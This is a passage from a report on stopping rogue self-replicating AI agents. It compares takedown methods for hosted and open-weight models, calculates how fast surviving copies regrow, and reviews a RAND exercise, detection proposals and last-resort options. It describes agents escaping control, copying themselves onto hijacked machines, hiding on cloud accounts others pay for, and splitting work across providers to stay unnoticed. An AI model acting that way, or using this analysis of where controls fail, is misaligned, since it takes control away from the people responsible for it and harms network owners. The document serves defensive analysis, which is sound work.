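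The income is doubtful because the agents would have to take business from experienced criminals, and banks would have to let the payments through. In 2026, Mythos 5 failed to raise the small sum it needed for a phone number. That was a single agent in a badly set up test, so it is weak evidence about thousands of agents working together, but starting to earn money may be harder than METR's estimate implies.

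METR thought it would be impractical for the authorities to shut down many small, hidden clusters of computers. Nobody has tested this, but the Conficker worm survived on nearly a million machines for more than five years, which makes it more plausible. METR's researchers disagreed about how large a population of rogue agents could become, and nobody has tested that either.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described a simpler version to Ortutay, in which an agent gets a cloud company to run it and the people paying don't know it's there. "They can't unplug you," Aguirre said. This overstates the agent's position, since the cloud company can switch off the machine as soon as someone questions the bill. Until then, the agent would have a computer that someone else is paying for.

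### What each lever can reach

The table applies the usual takedown methods to the three places where an agent's model might run. "Works" means the method could end the agent's activity, and "weakens" means it would slow the agent or remove some copies. "Evidence" means a reported case supports the judgement, though sometimes the case involves ordinary malware or human criminals. "Inference" means the judgement is based only on how such an agent would work.

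| Lever | Company's hosted model | Stolen access to a hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests to the model | Works (evidence) | Works once someone notices the theft (evidence) | No target (inference) |
| Switching off rented servers | Weakens (inference) | Weakens (inference) | Works if all copies are on rented servers; no target on hijacked machines (inference) |
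| Seizing servers or domain names the copies use to communicate | Weakens (evidence) | Weakens (inference) | Weakens; no target if the copies work alone (inference) |
| Removing copies from hijacked machines | Weakens (inference) | Weakens (inference) | Weakens (evidence from botnets) |
| Repairing the flaws the agent exploits | Weakens (evidence) | Weakens (inference) | Weakens (evidence from laboratory worms) |
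| Freezing money | Weakens if the agent pays for anything (inference) | Weakens, but the victim pays for the model (inference) | Weakens on rented servers; no target on hijacked machines (inference) |
| Arresting someone | No target, though courts can act against the company (inference) | Weakens if a person stole the access; no target if the agent did (inference) | Weakens if there is an operator; otherwise no target (inference) |

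Refusing requests is by far the most effective measure, and OpenAI's agents are the clearest example. After July 2026, the company shut down the models involved and didn't have to find every website where the agents had left messages. Taking the agents' internal message server offline and repairing it was less effective, as they were back on the internet less than two days after the server restarted.

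The prospects for a takedown look worst in the open-weight column, especially for agents running on hijacked machines. Police removed Emotet through the botnet's own servers, but copies that take no outside instructions would leave no such channel. Owners would have to clean their machines individually, and that approach worked very poorly against Conficker.

Arrests could discourage people from releasing an agent, but they wouldn't stop one that was already running without an operator, because there would be no one left to deter.

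All the copies of an open-weight agent probably share the same model. This weakness may help defenders, because they can download the model and run it on their own computers to study how it fails, which they can't do with an unknown criminal.

### How quickly the survivors could grow back

A takedown that doesn't remove every copy must remove nearly all of them to have a lasting effect. If it removes a share s of the copies and the rest keep doubling every T hours, the population returns to its old size after T × log₂(1/(1 − s)) hours. Removing 90%, for example, leaves one copy in ten, so the population recovers after about 3.3 doublings.

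The table uses two of the growth rates estimated earlier. The faster one comes from Palisade's tests on easy targets, and the slower one is an interpretation of Zhou and Freeman's estimate for small models on household devices.

| Copies removed | Doublings to recover | If copies double every 2½ hours | If copies double every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2½ hours | 3 days |
| 90% | 3.3 | 8 hours | 10 days |
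| 99% | 6.6 | 17 hours | 20 days |
| 99.9% | 10 | 25 hours | 30 days |

Removing 99.9% of the copies would be an exceptional result for a police operation, but it would set the slower agent back by only a month, and police usually need months to prepare each takedown. Steady daily removal would probably work better against an agent like this than an occasional large operation, because it could bring the average number of successors per copy below one.

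These figures assume that plenty of vulnerable machines remain and that defenders do nothing else after the takedown. If owners repaired each machine as they cleaned it, the surviving copies would have fewer machines to spread to. Repairs help less against an agent that changes its methods, because a single repair no longer stops every copy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2026).

The speed at which an agent copies itself matters less if it runs on a hosted model, because the provider can stop any number of copies by refusing their requests. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it linked to the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. It banned the accounts within roughly ten days. An agent that doubled every three days would have multiplied tenfold in that time. The extra copies would have done more damage before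 the ban, but they wouldn't have made it harder to impose. If the agent had instead run an open-weight model on hijacked machines, defenders would have had ten times as many machines to clean.

### A rehearsal with American officials

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise about a rogue AI that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times, starting in spring 2025. The 50 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts.

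In the scenario, a huge cyberattack disrupts vehicles, drones, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The government couldn't easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first week could have made the right response much harder the following week.

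Participants identified countermeasures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face similarly removed OpenAI's agents from its servers before it knew whose they were. But attribution matters most for hosted models, where a takedown would work best, because defenders must know which company runs a model to cut it off.

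Participants thought the US government had little ability to shut down the affected devices. The government would depend on the companies that make and operate them, many of which might be abroad, and nobody had a plan ready. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as widely as in the scenario.

That last judgement is weak evidence about real agents, because RAND wrote the extent of the spread into the scenario. The exercise is better evidence that experienced officials would not know whom to call. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted to be able to analyse AI systems quickly, and also wanted more resilient infrastructure with backup systems and a detailed response plan.

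### Who would be allowed to act?

A model company or hosting company can usually close an account under its own terms, without the court orders that police need to clean hijacked machines. If an agent spread to hijacked machines in 50 countries, police might need many separate orders, and the agent could keep copying itself while they sought them.

Governments could move faster by letting private companies act for them. The legal and policy site Just Security discusses a new US programme under which private firms would carry out cyber operations for the government. It argues that the administration is probably open to including operations run by AI agents, since the memo on the programme doesn't exclude them. This might speed up the response, but it would also put more autonomous hacking agents on other people's networks. Just Security connects the issue to "highly autonomous cyber-capable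 agents", AI systems that could match a sophisticated criminal group without human direction. If a defensive agent of that kind strayed from its task, it might have to be taken down too.

European governments face an additional problem because many leading hosted models belong to American companies. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the European Union needs to monitor agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models. Monitoring would help whichever model an agent used. Building European models would give Europe more control over its defensive tools, but it wouldn't let a European regulator shut down an agent running in an American data centre.

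### Putting the evidence together

An agent that uses several companies' services may look harmless to each of them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to increasingly spread their work across models and platforms, so that no single company sees enough to recognise an attack. They cite an intrusion that researchers discovered in February 2026, in which attackers used both OpenAI's models and Claude against Mexican government bodies and water utilities. The break-in at Hugging Face involved a similar problem, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each held evidence that the other lacked.

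One proposal is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, through which AI companies, cloud companies and others would share signs of malicious agents and coordinate their response. A related proposal is a standard format for alerts, so that companies receiving them could act quickly.

The exchange would have to handle sensitive information about customers and about companies' security failures. OpenAI's slow disclosure of the wiki episode suggests that companies may hesitate to report embarrassing incidents even when they have the facts. A false report shared through the exchange could also lead several companies to close an innocent customer's accounts at once. For open-weight agents, the exchange would have to rely on reports from cloud companies, internet providers and victims.

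### Delay, defend, detect, disrupt

Mittelsteadt and colleagues group the possible countermeasures into four layers: delaying the spread of dangerous hacking abilities, defending machines by making them harder to break into, detecting the agents, and disrupting those already active.

Companies can delay self-copying agents by protecting their models from theft and offering the most capable ones only to vetted customers. Vetting shuts out some honest researchers and small security firms that would have used the models for defence. Neither measure affects open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

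AI could help considerably with defence. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems found 86% and repaired 68% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. On average, each task took 45 minutes and cost $152. But installing a repair often takes longer than writing it. According to figures from 2024, organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and a hospital can't simply turn off its equipment to install an update.

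Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to prioritise detection, because defenders can't remove an agent they haven't found. Among other things, they propose using AI systems to sort through security alerts, which has already worked for Hugging Face, and setting up decoys to attract AI attackers. In one experiment, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on decoys. Decoys could therefore waste an agent's time as well as reveal it, although better models might learn to recognise them.

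Another proposal would give agents that deal with critical infrastructure, such as power companies, a verifiable identity, much as Web Bot Auth does for agents that visit websites. This would make it possible to track agents, and perhaps the people who use them, from one organisation to another, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend investing in technology that protects privacy.

Defenders could also plant text that confuses an agent or changes its behaviour, which would have no effect on ordinary malware. But they would have to guess where the agent would look, and AI companies keep making their models more resistant to such tricks. Planted text might protect a few important systems, but it is too unreliable to be the main defence.

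### Checking who rents computing power

Restricting access to computing power seems more promising, because an agent needs it all the time. Cloud companies currently check mainly that a customer can pay, though businesses may also have to give a registration or tax number. Stricter rules could require proof of identity to rent powerful processors, and could let only registered agents open accounts or make large payments.

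These checks would address Aguirre's scenario, since an agent would need a convincing customer behind it to rent a machine. The burden would fall mostly on honest customers, who would wait longer and hand over more documents. Exempting small orders would spare most of them, but a replicator may need very little computing power on each machine. The Toronto worm's model, for example, fitted on a single GPU. The checks also wouldn't stop an agent that hijacks machines instead of renting them.

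A cloud company could respond to early signs of a rogue agent by suspending a login or slowing the processors, and switch off the power only when it had strong evidence. Slowing the processors would slow the agent's thinking as well as its traffic, so it might work well against a model that spends most of its time planning. If the alarm were false, the customer's service would run slower but stay online.

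### Options of last resort

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, examines three drastic methods that the United States might be able to use, alone and at short notice, to stop a rogue AI that has already spread around the world everywhere at once. Vermeer assumed that the AI threatened both human well-being on a huge scale and the survival of the US government, which is far beyond anything that agents did in 2026.

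The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging voltages through wires and electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

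Many computers might still survive the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding weakens it about tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The pulse could badly damage the power grid, leaving people without electricity while copies of the AI kept running in shielded buildings or were restored from backups. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. Vermeer considers the option highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances.

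Shutting down the internet would avoid the explosions but would still damage society. A government could try to disrupt the systems that direct traffic between networks or translate web addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. This could stop copies from spreading and coordinating, but it would also cut off hospitals, banks and the people trying to respond. Vermeer doubts it would fully work, because the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner.

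The third option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt down the rogue AI or compete with it for computing resources. These programs could be far more selective than a shutdown. But they remain speculative, might fail against a sophisticated opponent, and could themselves escape control. They might also have to break into hijacked computers without the owners' consent.

Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres or splitting a network. For an agent like those of 2026, these are the relevant measures, and they work best while the agent is still on a few machines whose owners are willing to switch them off.
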